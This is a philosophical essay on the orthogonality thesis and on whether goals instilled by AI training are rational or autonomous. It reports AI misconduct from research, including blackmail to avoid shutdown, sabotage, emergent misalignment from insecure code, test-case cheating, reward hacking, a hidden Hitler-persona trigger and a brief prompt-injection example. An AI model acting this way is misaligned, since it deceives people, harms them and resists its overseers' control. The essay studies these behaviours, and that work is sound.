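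Hume also argues that a passion, his word for desires and emotions alike, doesn't represent anything. An angry man is no more making a claim about the world than a man who is thirsty or more than five feet tall, so his anger can't be false. Hume thinks we can call a passion unreasonable only when it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that won't work. Even then, he thinks the fault is in the judgement. Someone who wants a fruit because he expects it to be delicious stops wanting it once he learns that it isn't. But a preference that involves neither mistake isn't contrary to reason, even if someone would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

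This applies to good desires as well as terrible ones. Hume says that benevolence, love of life and kindness to children are instincts "originally implanted in our natures", and that we mistake them for reason because they are calm. So a parent's concern for a child has no more rational an origin than a goal that comes from training, and Hume doesn't think less of it for that. He would call the assistant's desire for prime word counts unreasonable only if it involved a mistake, such as believing that users like them.

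### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph of intelligence against final goals, nearly every point represents an agent that could exist in principle. For example, a highly intelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated motivations. An agent may not have a goal unless the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, and that connection takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. Some combinations of intelligence and goals might also be unstable in minds that can modify themselves, since an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

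In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, says that the thesis is false if taken literally because, for example, an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not function. He defends a restricted version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies even this version must hold that, for some such goal, no pattern of reinforcement learning could ever train a highly efficient agent to pursue it, and that a strongly motivated human society could not design such an agent in a million years.

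Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers define it so that an agent can be irrational just because of what it ultimately wants. Under that definition, a fully rational agent could not have certain final goals.

If Hume is right that beliefs alone cannot motivate, Bostrom can reject the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs that necessarily motivate it. But Bostrom describes three ways his thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be possible to build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. This last system would have no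 goals if a goal is what a desire aims at, so Bostrom needs a looser sense in which a system has a goal if it steers events towards some outcome.

### Future-Tuesday-Indifference

To show how an agent might be intelligent without being rational, Bostrom quotes an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone, but he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer terribly on a Tuesday than have the mildest pain on any other day.

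Suppose he needs an operation. On Wednesday the hospital can give him an anaesthetic, and he will feel 1 unit of pain. On Tuesday there is no anaesthetic, and he will feel 100. On Sunday he counts the Tuesday pain as 0, compares it with 1, and books the operation for Tuesday. He knows how much the operation will hurt and that he will mind the pain when it comes.

*Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) explains that Parfit thinks this pattern of concern is irrational because it draws an arbitrary distinction. The day of the week makes no difference to the pain. Parfit (1995) compares the pattern to the common habit of postponing an ordeal even though waiting will make it worse. He says that the extra pain is a reason not to postpone, whereas the delay is no reason to postpone, since a later ordeal is no less painful and no less ours.

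Parfit (2001) distinguishes what we have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational to do, which depends on our beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into a canal, though he has no reason to. The man who books the operation has the facts right, so Parfit does not excuse him as misinformed.

A Humean can reply that the man who books his operation for Tuesday passes both of Hume's tests. His preference involves no false belief, and the booking is an effective way to get what he wants. Hume even says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, calls the general position subjectivism. It holds that our reasons come from our desires and, in its simplest form, that those desires are not open to rational criticism.

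*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes and criticises a different defence of the man, by the philosopher Sharon Street. In Parfit's version, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he will try to cancel the operation he arranged on Sunday. Street instead imagines Indy, who doesn't mind Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays, because on those days he becomes detached from it, as a monk might, and hardly suffers. Indy seems fairly sensible, but the paper objects that he is just scheduling pain for days when it won't bother him. To test whether he cares about the day itself, it offers him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, when someone will first convince him that it is Wednesday so that he feels the pain in full. Choosing the Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while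 choosing the Tuesday would make him look as irrational as Parfit's man.

This removes a distraction from the example, but the example still depends on our finding the choice irrational. A Humean who accepts Hume's claim about the scratched finger can also accept that Tuesday-indifference is not irrational.

Bostrom doesn't have to decide whether the man is irrational or only very strange. His argument requires only that the man can still be intelligent, and such a person could be superb at predicting how much each operation will hurt and at getting the appointment he wants.

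### Judging a goal without asking where it came from

Parfit criticises the man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays without saying how he acquired it. Suppose someone had offered him a fortune to take a pill that would cause it, and he had sensibly accepted. If T includes choosing to acquire a goal, his indifference was reachable. But it would be just as arbitrary to distinguish Tuesday from Wednesday, so anyone who agrees with Parfit must deny that being reachable is enough to make a goal rational.

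It isn't clear that a rational goal must be reachable, either. Most of us care about our future pain whichever day it will come, and few of us reasoned our way to this concern. On Parfit's view, the concern makes sense because of what pain is like, which doesn't depend on how we came to care about it. He could say something similar about a trained assistant. Training might give it a final desire to be honest and a final desire to write responses with a prime number of words, and there may be a good reason to care about honesty but none to care about whether a word count is prime.

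Hume would deny that reason can rank the two desires, but he would not ask about their origin either. This doesn't refute the historical claim that a rational goal must have come about by permitted steps, since we could require a goal to have both worthwhile content and the right history. But the requirement about history needs its own argument.

### Possible goals and reachable goals

The orthogonality thesis is about whether an agent with a certain level of intelligence and a certain final goal could exist, not whether a particular agent could reach that goal from its current beliefs and desires. For instance, the honest assistant can't reach honesty as a final goal under the narrow T, but an equally intelligent assistant that values honesty for its own sake could still exist. The thesis could be true even if no agent ever changed its final goals by reasoning.

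We also can't infer from the thesis which goals training is likely to produce. Bostrom notes that even if nearly every combination of intelligence and final goals is logically possible, it may not be easy to give a superintelligent system a particular goal. Armstrong says the people who build the first advanced systems will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that making a system intelligent won't guarantee good goals.

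Some objections to the thesis concern what is likely rather than what is possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that stories about superintelligent paper-clip makers are unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values. In evolved organisms the two developed together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This connection may explain why no animal devotes its life to calculating pi, but it doesn't show that no intelligent system could.

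In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung discusses a similar suggestion by Peter Railton, that the abilities to respond properly to evidence and to ethically relevant features may develop together. If so, removing a highly intelligent system's sensitivity to ethics might damage its intelligence. Dung accepts that this is compatible with the thesis as Bostrom states it, but adds that it may conflict with the spirit of the thesis, because it would make an immoral superintelligence unlikely.

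### Why arguments about risk begin with training

The orthogonality thesis can't show by itself that AI is dangerous, since an agent may be possible without anyone ever building it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explains that the usual argument combines two claims. The first is the thesis itself, according to which training a system to be very capable doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or anything else in particular. The second is that it is hard to give a system the values we want, or at least to be confident before deployment that we have done so. Tarsney is not sure whether the second claim will turn out to be true.

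Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reviews several ways a system might end up with goals people don't want it to have. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Training may also produce a goal that works well in the training environment but leads to bad behaviour elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. And developers may fail to detect a bad goal, particularly if the system has reason to hide it. In all these cases the system gets the bad goal from training, rather than by starting with good final goals and reasoning its way out of them.

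An agent that starts with a bad final goal may reason that it should take power from people, because power is useful for almost any final goal. The argument therefore combines an installed final goal with an instrumental goal that the agent can reach by reasoning. A system that cared enough about people could also see that power would be useful and still decide not to take it. Thorstad makes this point about himself when he says that more money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

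Thorstad doubts that training will produce goals bad enough for a catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care about something else so much that this loss hardly mattered to it. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

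The answer shows that GPT-4o could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would pursue. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the same model recommended a bank robbery. This recommendation was also only an answer to a question, but it suggests that the model's good answers depended on its training as well as its understanding.

### Would an intelligent system give up a bad goal?

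Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that a sufficiently intelligent system could correct its own goals. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they argue that people who use the orthogonality thesis to predict disaster are using "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent machine would be out of our control is about general intelligence, which includes everything people can do, while the claim that intelligence can go with any goal is only about skill at achieving goals. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but the two then don't combine into a valid argument.

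People can think about their goals and change them. Even someone brought up to care only about counting sand could reflect on this and stop. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that exceeds us at everything couldn't do the same.

Müller and Cannon also consider whether skill at achieving goals would be dangerous enough by itself. In a scenario from Stephen Omohundro, a chess computer realises that it needs electricity and that killing everyone might help it win. To work this out, it has to think about its wider situation as well as chess moves. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it would do that but never ask whether winning was worth it. People who fear such machines imagine a Go program thinking that it can't win if someone turns it off, but never that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out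 the second.

Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider both thoughts but might accept only the first. Being able to consider a claim is different from concluding that it is true. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means "important for winning at Go", nothing is more important than winning, and a superintelligent program would know this. If it means something else, such as "required by the Ten Commandments", the program might agree that killing everyone was wrong by that standard and not care.

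Müller and Cannon anticipated part of this reply. They say that anyone who thinks goals can be judged only by other goals should state this assumption and defend it.

Häggström adds that an agent needs some standard for comparing goals. A paper-clip maximiser can judge goals only by its present one, so he agrees with Bostrom that it will usually keep that goal. He imagines an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paper clip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser accepts because the offer results in more paper clips.

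The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paper clip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more than paper clips. Häggström answered that if it could, its goal must have been to make paper clips until it found something worthier, not simply to maximise them. But someone could say this about any change of mind, including Scrooge's, and then no example could show an agent reasoning its way out of a final goal. Häggström later admits that the answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

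His point about standards is more convincing. The chess computer can search beyond the board for ways to win without having a standard for deciding whether winning matters. Even if it judged that winning wasn't worth pursuing, it would need a further permitted step to stop pursuing it. People sometimes take this step, so intelligence doesn't prevent it, but that doesn't show that every intelligent system would. Häggström leaves open how often a superintelligent system would reflect on its final goals, and says this may depend on its design.

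Dung makes a similar distinction between ability and motive. A superintelligent machine might write the world's best papers on ethics and have no desire to follow them. To explain why people do change their goals, he suggests that our real final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This would leave people with very few final goals, and it is hard to believe that a parent's love for a child is only a means of satisfying such drives. His other suggestion, that reasoning may affect final goals in people but not in AI systems, is more plausible, but it needs evidence about how AI systems get their goals.

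### If there are moral truths

Moral realists believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants or thinks, and these could provide the standard that a paper-clip maximiser lacks. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that someone who didn't care what happened to them on Tuesdays would start to care if they were fully rational, and that a vastly intelligent machine would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paper clips aren't. A machine capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, the essay argues, and if it can discover abstract truths about mathematics, it might also discover moral ones. The essay gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true.

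One reader replied that even a moral realist can accept the thesis. Good reasoning makes a set of beliefs more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets of moral beliefs and no way for a reasoner to tell which one is true. An agent that starts with bad enough assumptions could reason perfectly and never find the truth. The author answered that reasoning can also give us new insights. Both believe in moral truths, but they disagree about what good reasoning includes.

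Häggström says that morality would stop the paper-clip maximiser only if three things were true: there are moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but accepts that most of his reasoning would fail if it did. Even then, people might not be safe. If the moral truth were that only pleasure has value, a superintelligent machine might replace us with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter.

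Dung questions whether knowing moral truths would lead a machine to act on them. In a 2020 survey, 41% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. On a strong version of this view, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung argues that internalism is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists can agree that a professor might know everything in the ethics literature and feel no motivation to be good, but they deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to be. Similarly, if a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paper clips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, so internalism offers little reassurance about how a machine that knows ethics would act.

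A realist could reply that such a machine would lack some moral knowledge, and so would not be superintelligent in every respect. But it might still be better than any person at making and carrying out plans, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

Dung also offers evidence from training. Developers can train a system to be very good at getting almost any reward, even a pointless one, and some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing properly. Dung thinks the reward seems to determine such a system's final goal, at least if we attribute goals based on patterns in behaviour. But as in the example of the honest assistant, the same rewards could produce a final goal, an instrumental goal or a habit. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could give a system the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

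Building on a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström pictures a system's final goal as a point that may move as the system reflects. At one extreme, a system could settle on almost any goal. At the other, every system would end up with the one goal that morality prescribes. Between these extremes, systems might settle on one of a limited number of goals. Developers would then not have to give a system exactly the right goal, but they would have to start it close enough to a good one that it would get there by reflecting.

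## Whether tests of how a goal was acquired apply to training

Hume and Parfit both judge a desire without asking where it came from. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) retells a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which the origin seems to matter. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth works less and is thriving in her own way, but the dean can't accept this, so he hypnotises her until her motives match Ann's. Although the two women now want much the same things, it is natural to think that Ann is autonomous and that the dean has badly damaged Beth's autonomy. The obvious explanation is that they came to love work in different ways.

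Autonomy here means governing oneself rather than having one's actions and desires imposed from outside. It differs from rationality, since Parfit could find nothing wrong with Beth's wanting to do her research if the research is worth doing. The case therefore gives only indirect support to the historical claim that a goal is rational only if the agent acquired it by permitted steps. But philosophers of autonomy have thought hard about what makes a goal's history bad, so their tests are a good place to look for a defect in goals that come from training.

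### Four procedural tests

A procedural test judges a goal by how the agent acquired it or by whether it would survive reflection, and not by what it is a goal for. Suppose an agent has a goal. According to each test, the goal passes if the following is true:

- Richard Brandt: the agent would still have the goal after repeatedly and vividly bringing to mind all the relevant facts available to it.
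- Harry Frankfurt: the agent, on reflection, wants to be moved by the goal.
- John Christman: the agent would not reject the goal on learning how it arose.
- Alfred Mele: the process that produced the goal did not bypass the agent's capacities for control over its own mental life.

Brandt called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy". Suppose a man dislikes all dogs because one frightened him when he was three. If the dislike would fade when he kept dwelling on what he knows about dogs, Brandt would call the dislike irrational. The reflection is meant to be value-free, so nobody tells the man which desires he should have. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that the procedure confuses conditioning with deliberation, and that it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

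On Frankfurt's account of free action, a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants not to be moved by that desire isn't acting freely if he smokes anyway. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* asks what gives the second, higher desire its authority. If the authority has to come from a still higher desire, that desire needs authority too, and the regress has no obvious end. Gary Watson tried to stop it by making reason a separate source of value, but then we need to know why reason should take priority when it conflicts with desire.

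Brandt's and Frankfurt's tests concern the agent as it is now and how it would respond to facts or reflection. Mele's test concerns how the agent acquired the goal, and Christman's concerns how the agent now reacts to that history. Beth passes Brandt's test because no fact about research need weaken her new love of work, and she passes Frankfurt's because she approves of it. Whether she passes Christman's depends on whether she would be horrified or grateful if she found out about the dean. She fails Mele's however she feels, because hypnosis bypassed her judgement.

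### A blank network, a retrained assistant and a prompt

A system can acquire a goal in at least three ways, and the tests give different results across them. Training may give a network with random parameters its first goals, or it may change the goals of a system that already has some. A user may also give a system a goal by writing an instruction in a prompt, which does not change its parameters.

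| Test | First goals of a blank network | Later training of a system with goals | Instruction in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | We can apply it only after training, when the system can take in facts | It applies to the new goal | It applies, and the goal may lapse if it rests on a mistake about the user |
| Frankfurt | The system must judge by standards that the same training produced | Training may have changed its standards too | The system can judge by standards it had before the prompt |
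| Christman | We can tell the system its history only afterwards | We can describe the change beforehand as well as afterwards | The system can often see where the goal came from |
| Mele | There are no capacities to bypass | Training bypasses whatever capacities the system has, unless it chose the change | The instruction usually goes through the system's own judgement |

Mele's test doesn't clearly apply at the start of pre-training. A network with random parameters presumably can't control its mental life, so training has no judgement to bypass. A baby's first hunger likewise bypasses no judgement. But it would be a mistake to say that the network's first goals pass the test, because that would imply that its judgement had been protected.

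Another of Mele's conditions does fit. On Bales's reading, implanting a desire in a being at its creation counts as compulsion if the being is then practically unable to shed that desire. We could ask whether this is true of the finished system. People arguably start life with desires they can't shed too, such as those for food and warmth, but Bales thinks these don't undermine our autonomy because we also have many desires that we can shed or that we developed in better ways.

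It is hard to say when a network stops being blank, because a base model may represent thousands of goals without having a settled one of its own. Capacities for control probably also develop gradually, so at some point in training there may be no fact about whether a change bypassed them.

The test applies much more clearly to a system that can already weigh evidence and compare plans using goals it has. The honest assistant has these abilities before training makes honesty one of its final goals, but it doesn't get to decide whether to adopt the new goal. Bales notes that changing an AI system's desires during training might amount to brainwashing, but he sets the issue aside because his argument is about creation.

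Two things complicate the comparison with Beth. First, a model's existing preferences can affect what training changes, because they help determine which outputs the algorithm scores. Second, a system might choose the change. If the assistant agrees to retraining because users give more work to honest assistants, the change comes about partly through its own capacities for control.

Brandt's test is hard to apply to a trained model. We could make the model dwell on the facts by putting them in a conversation, but any change may disappear when the conversation ends. Or we could repeatedly train the model on the facts, which might remove the goal for good, but that would be more of the process whose results we wanted to judge. In people, thinking and training are not so cleanly divided, because thinking vividly about something also makes lasting changes to the brain. The complaint that Brandt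 mixes up conditioning and deliberation is easier to understand in a machine, where they are separate operations.

An instruction in a prompt is usually the least troubling case. If a user asks for replies in French, the assistant can compare the request with its other goals and decline it. If it already wants to do what users ask, the new goal is instrumental and reachable even under the narrow T. Christman's test is useful when something goes wrong. Suppose an assistant is summarising a web page that contains a hidden line telling it to recommend a certain bank, and it complies because it mistakes the line for the user's request. The goal fails the test if the assistant would drop it on learning who wrote the line.

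### Approval that training produced

The objection to asking a system whether it approves of its goals is that its answer proves nothing, because the training that produced the goals also produced the approval. In the same way, Beth would tell us after hypnosis that she likes working hard.

The usual reply is that human upbringing also gives people both their values and their approval of those values. In McDowell's picture of upbringing, a woman raised among considerate people learns from them to value consideration and to approve of valuing it. If a shared source made approval worthless, nobody's approval of her own values would be worth anything. The reply is right about that, but approval can still be weak evidence for some people and strong for others, and we need to know what makes the difference.

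One way to tell whether a system's approval of its goal is evidence for that goal is to ask how likely the approval would have been if the goal could not survive careful reflection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start at even odds on whether the goal would survive. If developers trained the system to say that it endorses its values, it may say so 99% of the time in either case, and hearing it leaves the odds unchanged. If developers never scored answers to such questions, a system like this might approve 90% of the time when its goal would survive and 30% of the time when it wouldn't. Approval would then triple the odds, giving a probability of 0.75. Approval is therefore uninformative if training would have produced it regardless, but the fact that the goal and the approval both came from training isn't enough to establish that.

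Human upbringing differs from training in degree. Parents can teach a child to say she approves, but they cannot adjust her until she means it, and she will also meet people who disagree with them. Developers can shape a model's approval more directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model on answers to questions about its own values, written to agree with the company's account of what those values should be. After such training, a model's agreement with the account is close to uninformative.

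The same researchers found that after training on documents about Claude's values, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The difference remained when developers added good examples of an assistant answering in line with those values, and it was still there in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model does not fully identify with the character it plays. Whatever the explanation, anyone applying Frankfurt's test has to decide whose approval counts, because a fluent account of what Claude endorses may reflect only knowledge about Claude.

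Before later training, we could ask the system whether it approves of the change, so that the change could not have caused its approval. But this biases the answer the other way. If Bostrom is right that agents tend to protect their final goals, a system will usually object to losing one, whether the replacement is better or worse. Beth would have said no to the dean beforehand and might thank him afterwards. It is still worth asking at both times, because a change is better supported if the earlier system accepts it for good reasons and the later one does not regret it than if only one of these is true.

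### The charge of manipulation

A more direct argument is that training is manipulation. Manipulating someone means changing what she wants by bypassing her judgement, and training changes what a system wants in the same way. So the resulting goals have a tainted history, whatever the system thinks of them.

The definition is too broad. Katsafanas came to love running by running, and that change also bypassed his judgement. Children learn manners through praise long before they can assess the reasons for them. Bales denies that a desire impairs autonomy just because it has an external cause, or even because another agent deliberately caused it. In his view, an influence on someone's desires is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for her as an agent.

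Manipulating a system is different from bypassing its judgement, though the argument had treated them as one thing. Bales says that only an agent can show disrespect, so a change that nobody intended need not be manipulation, even if it completely bypassed the system's judgement. For example, training on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly malicious, but no one had set out to make an ordinary assistant value harm for its own sake. Conversely, a developer who argues with a system in conversation, using claims he knows to be false, manipulates it without changing its parameters.

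Defenders of training prefer to compare it with education. Education includes a good deal of drill, so drill alone can't make training objectionable. But a good teacher also gives reasons, and the pupil gains abilities she can use to challenge the teacher's own opinions. A pupil who learns history from a patriotic teacher may end up less patriotic than the teacher. Whether training resembles this kind of education depends on what developers train on and what the system can do afterwards. Rewarding a system for one opinion and penalising any doubt about it is much closer to indoctrination than teaching it to assess arguments about that opinion, even if the same algorithm adjusts the parameters in both cases.

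### Bales on willing servants

A goal may have an objectionable history even if giving it to the system bypassed nobody's judgement. Bales imagines AI systems that want to serve us. He assumes they have moral status, meaning they matter for their own sake, and are roughly as sophisticated as people. They enjoy serving, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. They have wanted to serve since they began to exist, so nobody overwrote an earlier desire. But they want nothing unrelated to their service.

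Bales argues that creating such systems would impair their autonomy, partly because all their aims depend on human wishes. A servant wants to vacuum, for example, because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares the servant to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. He thinks the wife lacks self-respect, and that the servant lacks it more deeply because the wife has at least some desires of her own.

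The other part is about where the desire came from. The makers created the servants to be useful to them, and Bales thinks that treating someone as a tool disrespects her agency. He adds that Mele's account leads to a similar conclusion, because a servant with no contrary desires would in practice be unable to shed the desire to serve. But having no motive to give up a goal is different from being unable to give it up. To tell which is true of the servant, one would want to know how she responded to a good argument against serving.

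People might object that breeders gave labradors a love of retrieving because it was useful to hunters, and most of us see little wrong with that. Bales replies that a labrador wants plenty of other things, and often wants to fetch the ball long after its owner has had enough. A harder objection is that the servants are no worse off, since otherwise they would not have existed. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without making anybody worse off. A husband who thinks his wife should eat more healthily may wrong her by changing her restaurant order while she is away from the table. Bales also borrows a case from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. That seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life.

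Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on history and on relations with others, and he admits that he may be applying human standards where they don't belong. His moral conclusion is about what people should create. Even if it is right, a servant's desire to serve could be coherent, well informed and free of any mistake in reasoning. Bales also doesn't condemn every goal that a developer chooses. He suspects that a created being can be autonomous if its maker had its flourishing in mind and left it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue that flourishing. An assistant that cares about honesty among many other things is not a mere servant in his sense.

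### The same answers under different instructions

The comparison with education would be stronger if training worked through the system's understanding of what the training is about. A chemistry teacher can ask for an example of a dangerous mistake without teaching anyone to be careless, because the class understands why she asked. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code caused much less trouble when the request said the code was for a security course. In 2025 two teams turned this idea into inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and remove the instruction afterwards.

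Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals, even on unrelated questions. The researchers then trained a new model with "You always speak in Spanish" placed before each example, without changing the answers. When tested without the instruction, this model replied in English, though often still in capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on them without any instruction later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half of the training examples, the model reliably replied in French.

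They also tried the method on emergent misalignment. They trained models on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. These models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained without that line, but they still learned to write insecure code. The method also worked on a dataset in which the assistant only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

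The content of the instruction mattered. Telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error reduced the misalignment, but a placebo with nearly the same wording, which mentioned only that users often ask for code, did not. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a smaller model that Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an instruction that mentioned Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

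Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the answers less surprising to the model. In the usual training objective, the upward push on the score of the next word in the example equals one minus the probability the model gave that word. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so training changes the model less. This explanation requires the model's predictions to depend on what the instruction says, but it doesn't require the model to form a view about why its developers are training it.

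In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that cheated by handling only the test case the model could see. All the training examples were cheats, yet with two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems properly than it had before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. Across four comparisons, the more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it tended to prevent the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, none of the instructions brought out any cheating before training, but they still helped during training, so eliciting the behaviour can't fully explain the effect.

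Small changes of wording could also greatly weaken the effect. In an experiment on flattery, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. A person would take the two sentences to mean almost the same thing.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that inoculation can hide a disposition instead of preventing it. They trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary data plus 90 unusually formatted answers that matched Hitler's biography. When a question asked for that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, four never made the claim and three made it in at most 1% of answers. The inoculation failed in one model. With the instruction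 restored, the other nine made the claim almost every time.

More surprisingly, the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also often made the system play Hitler again. A system that understood and followed this instruction should have become less likely to play him. The words seem to have worked as a cue instead. So a prompt can bypass a system's judgement, as it does when it triggers a goal by resembling part of the training data.

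Dubiński and colleagues also returned to the security course. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an educational explanation gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions included a similar explanation about preparing a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The effect was very small in GPT-4o. The chemistry class should not become careless whenever someone mentions teaching, so at least some of these models had learned something other than the reason for the request.

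The experiments count against the idea that training reinforces whatever behaviour it rewards, regardless of what the model represents. Training on the same answers produced different dispositions, and irrelevant instructions did not have the same effect as relevant ones. But the evidence does not establish that the model is like a pupil who understands the teacher's purpose, because a model that had learned which words usually accompany which behaviour could produce much of this pattern.

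### Training on the reasons for an action

Kutasov and colleagues compared training on good behaviour alone with training on good behaviour and the reasons for it. They started from a fault in Claude Sonnet 4, which in fictional scenarios would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. It did so 22% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of test.

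The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. This only reduced the rate to 15%. They then produced new examples by instructing the assistant to be honest and open and to respect legitimate rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of examples, but in the new ones it tended to discuss why. The best set of new examples reduced the rate to about 3%. The pattern was similar when the researchers used the same number of conversations from each dataset they compared.

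Examples that looked much less like the test gave a better result. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant's own future was never at stake. With 3 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text), this dataset brought the rate to near 1%, about the same as 85 million tokens of resisted temptations. Most of the benefit depended on the last stage of preparation, in which Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with Anthropic's statement of its values. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

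The advice also helped more in a broader automated audit of the model's conduct. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on made-up temptations like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on reasons seems closer to McDowell's picture of upbringing than training on the right behaviour alone.

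The statement of values is *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues published for Anthropic in January 2026. It describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and plays a central part in training. Anthropic says it explained its intentions and reasons because this makes training more likely to cultivate good values. Kutasov and colleagues tested a version of that idea by training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters, which described how the characters made their decisions. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

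The constitution also names several Claude models among its authors. Inviting a system to help write an account of its own values is a step towards asking for its endorsement, which makes it more like teaching a pupil who can answer back than like assigning a reward. The objection to trained approval still applies, since earlier training shaped what those models contributed. We could learn more from their involvement if we knew what they had objected to and whether the text changed as a result.

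The company ran these tests on its own models, and its researchers say they don't fully understand why the methods work. The examples with reasons also differed from the others in more than one way. They may have been more careful or more consistent, since rewriting an answer can improve it in many respects. The "reasons" were explanations in the assistant's visible replies, because the researchers had switched off its private reasoning for these datasets. Training made both such explanations and the refusals more likely. A model might learn both because they belong to the same sort of character, without the explanations leading it to refuse.

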